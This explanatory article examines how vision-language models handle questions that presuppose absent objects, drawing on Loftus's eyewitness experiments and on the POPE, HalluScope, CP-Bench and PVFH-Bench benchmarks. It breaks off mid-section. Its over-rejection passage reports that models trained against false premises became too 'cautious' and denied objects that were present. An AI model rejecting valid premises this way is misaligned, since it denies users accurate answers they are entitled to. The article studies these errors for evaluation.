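# Questions that presuppose absent objects as tests of visual grounding in vision-language models

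## Presupposition, visual grounding and suggestibility

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a piece of text and answers in text. Its answer can fit the image without coming from it, because the model may have drawn the answer from the question or from patterns in its training data about how such scenes usually look. One way to tell these sources apart is to ask about an object that is not in the image as if it were there.

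Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a table, a low stool and a window, but no chair. A user could send it to the model with one of three requests. "Describe the image" lets the model choose which objects to mention. "Is there a chair?" names an object but leaves open whether it is present. "What colour is the chair?" presupposes that it is. If the model replies "The chair is brown", we can't tell from the reply alone what went wrong. The model may have accepted the question's presupposition, misread the stool as a chair, guessed from what kitchens usually contain, or taken the user to mean the stool.

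The wording can reach the answer because of the way a VLM is built. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, list three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a network that aligns the two. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model that turns up in many experiments of this kind, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, identify the parts as a CLIP vision encoder, the language model Vicuna-1.5 and a small two-layer network between them. The encoder cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14, which makes 576 patches, and turns each patch into a vector. The small network converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The words of the question join them in a single sequence, and the language model predicts the next piece of text from that whole sequence, adds it to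 the end, and predicts again. Each step computes

P(next word | image patches, question, answer so far).

This formula doesn't require the answer to depend on the image patches. Without them, the model still produces an answer, because the question "What colour is the chair?" alone makes "brown" a more likely continuation than "seven".

*Visual grounding* is the dependence of an answer on what the image shows, so a grounded answer changes with the picture when the question stays the same. *Suggestibility* is a change in an answer caused by the question's wording when the image stays the same. A model can have both properties. For example, it might name the right colour for every chair in the image but invent a colour when asked about a chair that is absent. "Is there a chair?" and "What colour is the chair?" call for different replies from anyone, so a test of suggestibility should compare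 only whether each reply implies that there is a chair.

### What a question takes for granted

A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts or asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as information that speakers mark, by their choice of words, as outside their main point. Linguists call the words that mark it triggers. The relevant trigger here is the definite description, a phrase such as "the chair" or "Jo's cat", which speakers normally use only if there is a chair or cat to refer to.

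A presupposition, unlike an ordinary consequence, survives when the speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020), a study of whether language models draw such inferences, illustrates this with the sentence "Jo's cat yawned". The sentence implies that Jo has a cat, and so do "Jo's cat didn't yawn", "Did Jo's cat yawn?" and "If Jo's cat yawned, it's OK". The original sentence also implies that something yawned, but the other three do not. Linguists call this survival projection. In a richer example from an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who asks whether it is the knave that stole the tarts takes for granted that there is a knave, that there were tarts, and that somebody stole them, and asks only who did it.

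"The chair is red", "The chair is not red", "Is the chair red?" and "What colour is the chair?" all presuppose that there is a chair, but "Is there a chair?" does not. A *presupposing question*, such as "What colour is the chair?", takes an object's presence for granted and asks something else about it. A *direct existence question*, such as "Is there a chair?", asks whether an object is present.

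If there is no chair in the kitchen, "brown", "It isn't brown" and "I can't make out its colour in this light" are all wrong. The last two sound cautious, but because of projection they still presuppose that there is a chair. Only a reply that says there is no chair is correct. Such a reply is called *premise rejection*, and one that proceeds as if the chair were there is called *premise acceptance*. A presupposing question is therefore a harder test than its simple wording suggests, because the correct reply does not have the form that the question invites.

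Human listeners do not often step outside a question in this way, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of why. His *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) compares a conversation to a baseball game, with a score that includes whatever everyone is currently taking for granted. A baseball player who walks to first base after only three balls has broken the rules, but the rules of conversation are looser. If a speaker says something that requires a presupposition P, and nobody was presupposing P just before, then P becomes part of what everyone takes for granted, other things being equal and within certain limits. Lewis called this the rule of *accommodation*. Jeretič and colleagues give an example in which Jordan tells Harper that the King of Sweden wears glasses. Harper did not know that Sweden had a king, and learns it from the remark even though Jordan never stated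 it directly.

Lewis qualifies his account in two ways that bear on the kitchen example. The rule holds "provided that nobody objects", so the presupposition does not take hold if a hearer answers "But France has three kings!" The parties to a conversation may also only purport to take something for granted, for the sake of the argument, so a hearer who goes along with "the chair" has not thereby formed a belief about chairs. *Lewis*, an MIT lecture handout on the same paper, raises a further possible limit: we might fill a gap with whatever the sentence requires, but do we give up something we already believe? Harper had no view about Swedish kings, whereas someone looking at a kitchen without a chair has evidence that there is no chair.

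On Lewis's account, "the F" refers to the most salient F in the situation, so a cat dashing about the room can be called "the cat" without having been mentioned before. A cooperative hearer asked about "the chair" will therefore look for something the phrase could refer to, and in a kitchen with one low stool, the stool is the obvious candidate.

### Leading questions and the barn

Psychologists measured how false presuppositions affect people's reports decades before anyone could test machines this way. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, Loftus (1975) showed films to 490 people over four experiments and varied the presuppositions in the questions that followed. In the experiment most relevant to absent objects, 150 students at the University of Washington watched a short videotape of a car accident and then answered ten questions about it. Half were asked how fast a white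 sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the videotape showed no barn. The other half were asked the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, without seeing the tape again, all the students answered ten new questions, the last of which was "Did you see a barn?" Of those whose earlier question had mentioned the barn, 17.3% (13 of 75) said yes, compared with 2.7% (2 of 75) of the others.

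The effect is large as a ratio, though more than four in five of the misled students still answered correctly. Some students in the first group may also have remembered the word "barn" from the questions a week earlier and assumed that they had seen one. Loftus ran another experiment to separate the effect of presupposing an object from the effect of merely mentioning it. She showed 150 new participants a three-minute film, shot from inside a car, which ends when the car hits a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group then answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that presupposed the same five things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group of fifty answered only the forty filler questions that the other groups also received. A week later, everyone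 answered the five direct questions.

| Thing not in the film | "Yes" after fillers only | "Yes" after a direct question | "Yes" after a presupposing question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Mean | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

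Mentioning an object may have had an effect by itself, but the difference between 8.4% and 15.6% was not statistically significant. Presupposing the object clearly had a larger effect than mentioning it. The row with the woman stands out because more than half of the group that read the false premise accepted it. A person was pushing the carriage, so this premise altered something the viewers had seen, while the others added something new. This is a single item, and a quarter of the control group also got it wrong, but it suggests that viewers accept a false premise more readily when something similar is in view.

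In one of the other two experiments, 150 students watched a film in which a car ran a stop sign. Later, 53% of those whose first question had presupposed the sign reported seeing it, compared with 35% of those whose question had mentioned only a right turn. Presupposing an object raises reports of it whether or not it exists, and when it does exist the effect looks like better memory. In the other experiment, forty students saw eight demonstrators burst into a classroom. Those who had read a question about "the twelve demonstrators" later recalled 8.85 on average, and those who had read "the four demonstrators" recalled 6.40. Only a tenth of each group recalled the exact number in the question, and the rest of the shift came from people whose estimates had moved part of the way toward it.

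An even smaller change of wording can affect what witnesses report. In a study also published in 1975, which Loftus summarises in the same paper, she and Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a multiple-car accident and immediately gave them a 22-item questionnaire. Of the six critical items, three asked about things that were in the film and three about things that were not. These items began "Did you see a ..." (for example, "a broken headlight") for half of the students and "Did you see the ..." for the other half. The students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen the thing, again whether or not it was in the film. Loftus observes that an investigator who says "the broken headlight" has in effect already told the witness that there was one.

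In her explanation, a student answers the question about the sports car by picturing the stretch of road with a barn beside it, and that picture becomes part of the student's memory of the film. A week later, the student consults the altered memory and finds a barn there. She writes that presuppositions are suited to this because they introduce information "without calling attention to it".

Loftus's experiments differ from tests of VLMs in both the evidence available and the response measured. Her students answered from memory about an accident that had taken a few seconds, and most of them probably did not remember the roadside well enough to rule out a barn. A VLM has the whole image in its input when it answers, including the evidence against the chair. Loftus's percentages come from answers to a later, direct question, and she does not report how many students objected to the barn when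 they first read about it. Tests of VLMs mostly score the reply to the presupposing question itself. The headlight study is closer to these tests, since the students answered immediately and the wording being tested was in the question they answered, but they too were relying on memory of a film. The experiments with people therefore show that a presupposition can lead someone to report an object that was not there, and that it does so more effectively than a mere mention. They do not explain how this would happen in a model that has the image available when it answers.

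### Object hallucination and the POPE test

Researchers studying VLMs began instead with absent objects that models mentioned without any suggestion from the prompt. *Object hallucination* means generating text that mentions objects inconsistent with the image or absent from it. The first measures used requests like "Describe the image". CHAIR, a metric that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects mentioned in a caption with a list of the objects in the image. It measures the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

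Li and colleagues found that the CHAIR score depended heavily on how they worded the instruction. When they told LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, to "generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of its captions contained an absent object, compared with 62.7% when they told it to "provide a brief description of the given image". The second instruction also produced longer captions, which have more room for mistakes. CHAIR also needs hand-made rules for finding objects in free text. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the open request with direct questions about whether an object was present, and called the result the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, or POPE.

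The design is simple. For each of 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection in which people have marked the objects, POPE has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that are there and three about objects that are not, so that "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time. The answer key comes from the marked objects, and any slip in the marking becomes a slip in the key. POPE has three settings, which differ in how they pick the absent objects:

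- *random*: any object that the photograph lacks;
- *popular*: the objects most frequent in the whole collection, among those that the photograph lacks;
- *adversarial*: the objects that most often appear together with what is in the photograph, among those that it lacks. Jayakumar and Thilak give the example of a snowboarding scene and a question about skis.

Li and colleagues made these choices because the models they tested tended to hallucinate objects that similar pictures usually contain. In captions from four models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent in MSCOCO. In captions of pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables.

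The results from 2023 show why the balance between "yes" and "no" matters.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | Share of "yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 99.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

Accuracy fell for every model as the absent objects became more plausible. But LLaVA said yes to nearly every question. If the test had asked only about absent objects, LLaVA would have seemed to see skis and refrigerators everywhere. The questions about present objects show that it may simply be inclined to say yes. A model that always says yes gets all of those questions right and scores 50% overall, but we can learn almost nothing from its answers about what it perceives.

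That habit also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments for their test. To show that POPE is stable under rewording, they put its questions to LLaVA in four versions ("Is there a ...", "Does the image contain a ...", "Have you noticed a ...", "Can you see a ...") and found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. The score hardly moved because LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every question, and a model that always does so scores 66.7 on a balanced set. All four versions were also direct questions that didn't presuppose the object. Their check on whether the answers reflect perception is more convincing, since they ran it on the two models with a reasonable mix of answers. InstructBLIP had answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 had answered "no" for 1,445, and five of those appeared in its captions.

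POPE is still in use. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the benchmark covers three image collections and 27,000 questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) combines it with another 9,000 questions, which ask about three absent objects for every present one, so a model that always said no would be right 75% of the time. Models have improved on POPE. Jayakumar and Thilak tested five models released in 2023 and 2024 and found F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.92 once they read "yes" and "no" correctly from each model's output, a step that evaluation code can get badly wrong. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 45% of the adversarial questions, slightly below the correct 50%.

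A good score on POPE shows that a model can usually say whether an object is in a picture when asked directly, but not how it responds when a question assumes the object is there. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which takes its idea from Loftus's experiments, opens with a picture that contains a newspaper but no magazine or television. When asked directly, the model correctly says there is no television and recognises that the object that looks like a magazine is not one. But when asked where the magazine is in relation to something else in the picture, the model gives the newspaper's position as the magazine's.

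## Comparing matched questions about the same image

The newspaper and the magazine come from a single picture. A tester can find out whether question wording causes such errors in general by keeping the image and the absent object the same and changing only the question. For the kitchen with no chair, the tester can compare the replies to "Describe the image", "Is there a chair?" and "What colour is the chair?"

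If the description mentions a chair, the request did not suggest it. The model either misread something in the picture or added a chair because kitchens usually have them. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on training VLMs with captions, makes the same point about caption requests, which name no object.

If the model reports a chair more often when asked "Is there a chair?" than when describing the image, the increase is an effect of mentioning the chair. This comparison is rough, because a description can omit a chair without denying that there is one, whereas the direct question requires an answer either way. Any further increase with "What colour is the chair?" is the added effect of presupposing the chair. However, this question also changes the model's task. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that a direct question asks the model to judge whether the object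 exists, while a presupposing question requires it to recognise for itself that the request depends on something absent.

Loftus's experiment with the school bus and the barn had the same three conditions, but she needed a separate group of students for each because hearing one question could affect a student's answers to the others. A tester can give the same VLM all three requests about the same image in separate conversations, so no answer influences the next. This produces a set of answers for each image, which is more informative than an average for each group.

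### HalluScope

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HalluScope on this logic. (It is unrelated to the system in *HalluScope* (2026), which detects and explains hallucinations.) The benchmark is meant to separate three causes of hallucination, which they describe on their project page as failures of perception, expectations about which objects occur together, and false assumptions in the prompt.

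HalluScope has two subsets of 3,000 images each, all from MSCOCO. In the "Instances" subset, the candidate objects come from MSCOCO's human labels. In the "Florence" subset, they come from Florence-2, an object detector that recognises a wider range of things. Each image has one object that is present and two that are absent. The *unrelated* absent object is a random one that does not fit the scene, and the *expected* absent object is one that usually occurs in such scenes. For a picture of a baseball game, the four questions are:

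| Object | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball bat (present) | "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" | Yes |
| Statue (unrelated, absent) | "Is a statue present in the image?" | No |
| Baseball cap (expected, absent) | "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" | No |
| Baseball cap (expected, absent) | "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" | There is no baseball cap |

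To find the expected object, Khayatan and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of objects goes together across all the images. Their measure is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If the two objects occurred independently, they would appear together in a share P(a) × P(b) of the images. PMI compares the actual share with this expected one. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain a cap and 100 contain a bat. We would expect two images to contain both by chance. If 50 do, the ratio is 25 and the PMI is about 3.2, using natural logarithms. Pairs that never appear together get a PMI of zero.

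An object can go well with one thing in a picture and badly with the rest, so Khayatan and colleagues add up its PMI with everything in the scene, ignoring negative values:

score(c) = sum of max(PMI(c, s), 0) over all objects s in the image

They rank all candidates by this score and take the highest one that their checks find absent. In the baseball scene, which contains a belt, sunglasses, a bat, a person and a chair, "baseball player" ranks first and "baseball cap" second, and the cap is the first that the checks find absent. The present object for the first question is the object in the scene with the highest PMI with the cap, which is the bat.

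Khayatan and colleagues tested five open models with seven to eight billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the Instances subset and the second is for Florence. The first three columns give the share of yes-or-no questions the model answered correctly, and the last gives the share of presupposing questions whose premise the model rejected.

| Model | Direct, present | Direct, unrelated absent | Direct, expected absent | Presupposing, expected absent |
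|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% / 96.9% | 94.1% / 91.7% | 64.9% / 73.3% | 41.6% / 47.0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% / 97.7% | 85.6% / 76.5% | 61.2% / 59.5% | 29.1% / 23.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% / 94.1% | 97.9% / 95.2% | 86.8% / 83.8% | 59.3% / 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% / 95.2% | 97.2% / 94.0% | 81.5% / 79.5% | 64.8% / 64.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% / 94.9% | 91.1% / 87.2% | 54.6% / 62.4% | 6.3% / 5.4% |

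All five models did well on present objects, and most did well on unrelated absent ones. Khayatan and colleagues write that accuracy on both kinds of question stayed above 85%, but Molmo scored 76.5% on unrelated objects in the Florence subset. They use these two results to estimate how often a model's visual recognition fails when the prompt doesn't mention the expected object. This is a reasonable check of recognition in general, but it is weaker evidence about the cap, because a model that recognises bats and can tell that there is no statue might still mistake some other headgear for a cap. HalluScope has no open request such as "Describe the image", which would show whether a model reports a cap that the prompt hasn't mentioned.

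Every model did worse on the expected object, and worse again when the question presupposed it. Khayatan and colleagues measure both drops from the average of the first two columns. On the Instances subset, InternVL3.5 dropped 54.7 points on the presupposing questions, but 31.5 of those points were already lost when the question only asked whether the expected object was there. Only the remaining 23 or so can be due to the change of question. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that presuppositions can be an even stronger cause of hallucination than expectations about which objects occur together. If we count only the additional drop from presupposing the object, it is larger than the first drop in nine of the ten cases (five models on two subsets), though for Qwen2.5-VL on Florence the difference is a tenth of a point. The exception is InternVL3.5 on Instances.

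The second step also changes more than whether the question mentions the cap or presupposes it. Khayatan and colleagues drew the direct questions from seven short templates, such as "Do you see a {obj} in the picture?", but had a language model, GPT-5 mini, write the presupposing questions from a caption of the image. In the baseball scene, the resulting question presupposes a logo as well as a cap, and places the cap on a batter who is in the picture. The true detail may make the false one easier to accept. The direct questions also end with an instruction to answer only yes or no, which the presupposing questions lack, so some of the difference may come from the answer format. Loftus and Zanni came much closer to changing one thing at a time when they replaced "a broken headlight" with "the broken headlight". "What colour is the baseball cap?" would match "Is there a baseball cap?" better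 than the question about the logo does.

### What the averages leave out

The most striking result of such a test would be a model that denies an object is present when asked directly, but accepts it when a question presupposes it. We call this a reversal. For example, a model might say there is no cap and then describe the cap's logo. *Antidote* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a reversal in a model that had been trained against hallucination. The model correctly answered that there was no car in an image, but when asked what brand the car was, it replied as if there were one.

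The averages in HalluScope's table don't show how often a model rejected an object when asked about it directly but accepted it when the question presupposed it. On the Instances subset, Qwen2.5-VL rejected the expected object in 81.5% of the direct questions and 64.8% of the presupposing ones. The difference of 16.7 percentage points may not equal the share of images on which the model reversed itself, because the two averages may come from different images. The model may also have accepted some objects when asked directly and rejected them when the question presupposed them, and each of these images cancels out a reversal in the averages.

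The averages limit the possible share of reversals. Let a be the share of images on which the model rejects the object when asked directly, b the share on which it rejects the object when the question presupposes it, and p the share of reversals.

1. The images that make up a are of two kinds: reversals, with share p, and images on which the model rejects the object both times, with share a − p.
2. The images with two rejections are also part of b, so a − p cannot be larger than b. Therefore p is at least a − b. It also cannot be negative.
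3. Every reversal includes a direct rejection, so p is at most a.
4. Every reversal includes an acceptance of the presupposing question, so p is at most 1 − b.

Together:

max(0, a − b) ≤ p ≤ min(a, 1 − b)

This is a case of the Fréchet inequalities, which limit how often two things can happen together when we know only how often each happens. For Qwen2.5-VL, the lower limit is 81.5 − 64.8 = 16.7%. The upper limit is the smaller of 81.5% and 100 − 64.8 = 35.2%, so the model reversed itself on somewhere between 16.7% and 35.2% of the images. Converted into numbers of images out of 3,000, the two extremes look like this:

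| Direct question | Presupposing question | Fewest possible reversals | Most possible reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the object | Rejects the object | 1,944 | 1,389 |
| Rejects the object | Accepts the object | 501 | 1,056 |
| Accepts the object | Rejects the object | 0 | 555 |
| Accepts the object | Accepts the object | 555 | 0 |

Both columns produce exactly the published averages, but they describe models that behave differently. In the column with the fewest reversals, the model accepted the object on 1,056 images when the question presupposed it. On 555 of these, more than half, it had also said yes to the direct question. Those errors may have nothing to do with presupposition, because the model may have mistaken something else in the image for the object. In the other column, every acceptance of a false premise is a reversal, so misperception, as measured by the direct question,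 explains none of them.

If the two answers were statistically independent, the share of reversals would be a × (1 − b), or 28.7%. The true share is probably lower, because an image that is difficult with one form of the question is probably difficult with the other too, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

For LLaVA-1.5, the lower limit is 54.6 − 6.3 = 48.3%, and the upper limit is 54.6%, since the model cannot reverse more rejections than it made. The range is narrow because LLaVA-1.5 accepted almost every false premise, so nearly all its direct rejections must have been followed by an acceptance. The same calculation for all five models on the Instances subset gives:

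| Model | Rejects when asked directly (a) | Rejects when presupposed (b) | Possible share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 41.6% | 23.3% to 58.4% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 61.2% | 29.1% | 32.1% to 61.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.8% | 59.3% | 27.5% to 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5% | 64.8% | 16.7% to 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.6% | 6.3% | 48.3% to 54.6% |

All the lower limits are well above zero, so each model must have rejected an object and then accepted it on hundreds of images. This is good evidence that poor visual recognition does not explain all the errors. But the ranges are often too wide to rank the models. LLaVA-1.5 certainly had a higher reversal rate than either Qwen model, but InternVL3.5's rate may be lower than Qwen2.5-VL's or higher than LLaVA-1.5's.

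A model that seldom rejects objects when asked directly has few rejections to reverse, so it helps to divide p by a, which gives the share of direct rejections that the model reversed. This share was between 20% and 43% for Qwen2.5-VL and between 88% and 100% for LLaVA-1.5. Dividing p by 1 − b instead gives the share of a model's errors on the presupposing questions that were reversals, which is between 47% and 100% for Qwen2.5-VL. Wang and colleagues report this second share for their own benchmark, PVFH-Bench, where it was over two thirds for models that reason in writing before they answer.

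This uncertainty is avoidable, because whoever runs the test has both answers for every image and can print the four counts in a paired table, which takes little more space than two averages. The table gives the exact share of reversals and of changes in the opposite direction. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the counts of these two kinds of change. Some answers will change with any rewording, so it would be useful to add a second paired table that shows how many. It would compare two versions of the direct question, such as "Is there a baseball cap in the image?" and "Can you find a baseball cap in this image?"

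### Crossing question form with object type

HalluScope varies the form of the question and the type of absent object. With two forms and two types there are four combinations, and a complete design would include them all. The present object adds a row of controls. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL on the Instances subset, arranged in this way:

| Object | Direct existence question | Presupposing question |
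|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, absent (statue) | 97.2% | missing |
| Expected, absent (baseball cap) | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Present (baseball bat) | 94.0% | missing |

The appendix to *When Prompts Override Vision* confirms these gaps. The instructions that Khayatan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini cover only questions that presuppose the expected object. There are apparently no questions like "What is the statue made of?" or "What colour is the baseball bat?"

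Without the statue question, we cannot tell whether presupposing an object misleads a model by itself or only when the scene already makes the object likely. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL rejected 97% of the premises about unrelated objects. Then presupposition would have almost no effect on its own, and the drop from 81.5% to 64.8% would depend on the scene making a cap likely. If it rejected only 65%, presupposing a statue would be as misleading as presupposing a cap, and the scene would hardly matter once the question presupposed the object. The first result would call for weakening the model's associations between scenes and objects, and the second for training it to check whether the objects presupposed in questions are present.

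Results between these extremes would be harder to interpret, because the effect of presupposition can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. For the expected object, errors rose from 18.5% to 35.2%, an increase of 16.7 points or a factor of 1.9. For unrelated objects, the error rate starts at only 2.8%. The same increase in points would make the missing figure 80.5%, while the same factor would raise errors to 5.3% and make the figure 94.7%. A result of 88% would show a smaller effect for unrelated objects in percentage points but a larger one as a ratio, so a report should give both.

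The gap also makes it harder to compare the effects of presupposition and expectation. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from relying too much on the text of the prompt and on expectations about which objects occur together. The results support this for the two causes combined, since the models did far worse when a question presupposed an expected object than when it asked directly about a statue. To say how much each cause contributes, we would need to know how the models respond when a question presupposes an unexpected object. In HalluScope we can only change the object first and the question second, so if the two causes reinforce each other, we would attribute their joint effect to presupposition. PVFH-Bench asks presupposing questions about ordinary absent objects, but it has no direct questions about the same objects, and its other absent objects are look-alikes.

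The question about the bat is a *true-premise control*, a presupposing question about an object that is in the image. It would catch a model that replied "There is no such thing in the picture" to every presupposing question. Such a model would reject all the false premises in HalluScope and score 100%. The direct question about the bat would not expose it, because the model might answer direct questions correctly. The control hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5, which rejects only 6.3% of premises. It matters much more for a score like Qwen2.5-VL's 64.8%, because we don't know how much of that score comes from looking at the image.

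Wu and colleagues included this control in their own benchmark, CP-Bench. Its test set has 500 presupposing questions about absent objects, chosen to fit the scene, and 500 about objects that are there. They report precision and recall, from which we can work out how often each model rejected a true premise. These are models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Rejects false premises | Rejects true premises |
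|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13% | 3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-4V | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 19% |

InstructBLIP rejected false premises more than twice as often as Qwen2-VL-7B, but it rejected true premises even more often than false ones, so its rejections are no evidence that it checked the image. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected few premises, but it was about four times as likely to reject a false one as a true one. The two best models rejected false premises almost five times as often as true ones, which shows that they used the image, but they also rejected about twice as many true premises as GPT-4V did.

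*Over-rejection*, the denial of objects that are in the image, can also be a side effect of training. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on false premises alone, it became too "cautious" in answering questions, so they added true premises to the training data. Khayatan and colleagues report a true-premise score, but on CP-Bench rather than on their own images. After they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to reject false premises, using a method they call HalluVL-DPO, its acceptance of true premises on CP-Bench fell from 100% to about 76%.

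The same thing happens with language models that answer questions without images. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for detecting false presuppositions on four sets of questions, and found that the methods that did better on false premises tended to do worse on true ones. The paper attributes this to weak fact-checking, in which models rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. In one test about cancer, Qwen2.5-7B, given all the reference passages, marked all 100 false presuppositions as false, but only 8 of the 116 true ones as true. A VLM has an advantage because it can check a premise against the image without looking anything up. But a VLM that rejected anything it couldn't clearly see would make the same kind of error with small or partly hidden objects.

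How much over-rejection matters depends on how often people ask about things that aren't there. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen looked at 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false presuppositions in about 13. They therefore combine the two scores as

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

If we apply these weights to the CP-Bench figures, GPT-4o handles the premise correctly in 82% of cases and LLaVA-1.5 in 86%, even though LLaVA-1.5 accepts nearly every premise. This doesn't establish that LLaVA-1.5 is the better model, because the 13% comes from a small sample of questions without images, the objects in CP-Bench are harder than most, and the calculation ignores whether the rest of the answer is right. A made-up car may also do more harm than an unnecessary denial. But the reversed order shows how much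 a ranking can depend on the mix of questions, so there is good reason to report the rejection of false premises and the acceptance of true ones separately.

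## Choosing the absent object and checking that it is absent

Scores on such a test also depend on which absent object the questions name. If a model wrongly reports a surfboard, a kettle or a chair in our kitchen, the likely cause differs for each. The surfboard is an unrelated object that resembles nothing in the picture, so reporting it suggests poor perception or a habit of saying yes. The kettle is an expected object, so reporting it suggests that the model guessed from what kitchens usually contain. The chair is a *look-alike* absent object, one that resembles something visible, so the model may have confused it with the stool. But kitchens usually contain chairs too, so the model may also have guessed.

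Bayes' rule shows how the causes combine. An observer with imperfect eyesight who wanted to be right as often as possible would judge an object by

odds(present | image) = odds(present | scene) × P(what is visible | present) / P(what is visible | absent)

The first factor is high for expected objects, and the ratio is high for look-alikes. Both are low for unrelated objects. Suppose three kitchens in four have a kettle, so the odds from the scene are 3. If the observer would overlook a kettle in only one picture in fifty, the odds after seeing none fall to 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and the answer should be no. A teaspoon might be just as common, but if the observer would overlook it half the time, the odds after seeing none are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and "yes" is the better guess. An expected object is therefore a fair test of grounding only if it is too large or too conspicuous to overlook.

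In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute VLMs' errors to expectations from the rest of the scene, which can outweigh weak evidence from the part of the image where the object would be. They replaced the objects in 50 POPE questions but kept the images. In a rural scene with a cow, for example, "Is there a truck in the image?" became "Is there a sheep in the image?" Half of the new questions were about absent objects that suit the scene, and half were about present objects that don't. Four models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the new ones, where guessing would give about 50. Li, Ling and colleagues chose the new objects by hand to be difficult, so the size of this drop may not be typical.

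The full benchmark uses absent objects that scored highly on CLIP, a model that can score how well a phrase matches a picture. The table compares these with randomly chosen absent objects. All the questions were direct, and the figures are the shares of absent objects that each system correctly reported as absent.

| System | Random absent object | Expected absent object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 84.5% |
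| Emu3 | 97.3% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 97.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.2% | 83.9% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 85.5% | 53.1% |

The last system is an object detector, which takes object names and returns the matching regions of the image. It doesn't converse with a user, yet it lost 32 points, about twice as many as any of the VLMs. So errors about expected objects need not come from a language model predicting what the scene contains. The detector may have learned the same associations between objects and scenes, or it may have matched the name to something similar. CLIP scores can't separate these explanations, because a picture of a cow in a field matches "sheep" through both the field and the cow's resemblance to a sheep. To separate them, a test should rate how expected each absent object is in the scene and how closely it resembles something present, and include objects that are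 high on one and low on the other.

Unrelated objects have a different weakness. Khayatan and colleagues use them to measure perception, but a model that recognised only the type of scene could correctly deny that there is a statue at a baseball game. A stricter check of perception asks about an object that is present but unlikely in the scene. Li, Ling and colleagues give the example of an office picture in which GPT-5 recognised a mouse but not a prominent train. When they replaced randomly chosen present objects with unlikely ones, the share that GPT-5 recognised fell from 81.5% to 71.9%, and Emu3's fell from 67.3% to 48.8%. Unlikely present objects would also make good true-premise controls, since a model that answers from the type of scene alone would wrongly reject the premise of "What colour is the train?"

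### Look-alikes in PVFH-Bench

Wang and colleagues designed PVFH-Bench to study what they call "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination", an error in which a false premise leads the model to treat a similar visible object as the absent one.

The benchmark has 258 photographs from MSCOCO. For each, Wang and colleagues had a VLM, Qwen3.5-Plus, name one clearly visible object and one absent object that a viewer could mistake it for at a glance. Their instructions offered lemon and lime, moth and butterfly, and crow and raven as examples of suitable pairs, and ruled out pairs such as "wine bottle" and "bottle", where the visible object belongs to both categories. They also had a model name an ordinary absent object, meaning anything concrete that does not appear in the image. Each photograph then received four questions. For the picture with the newspaper they would look like this:

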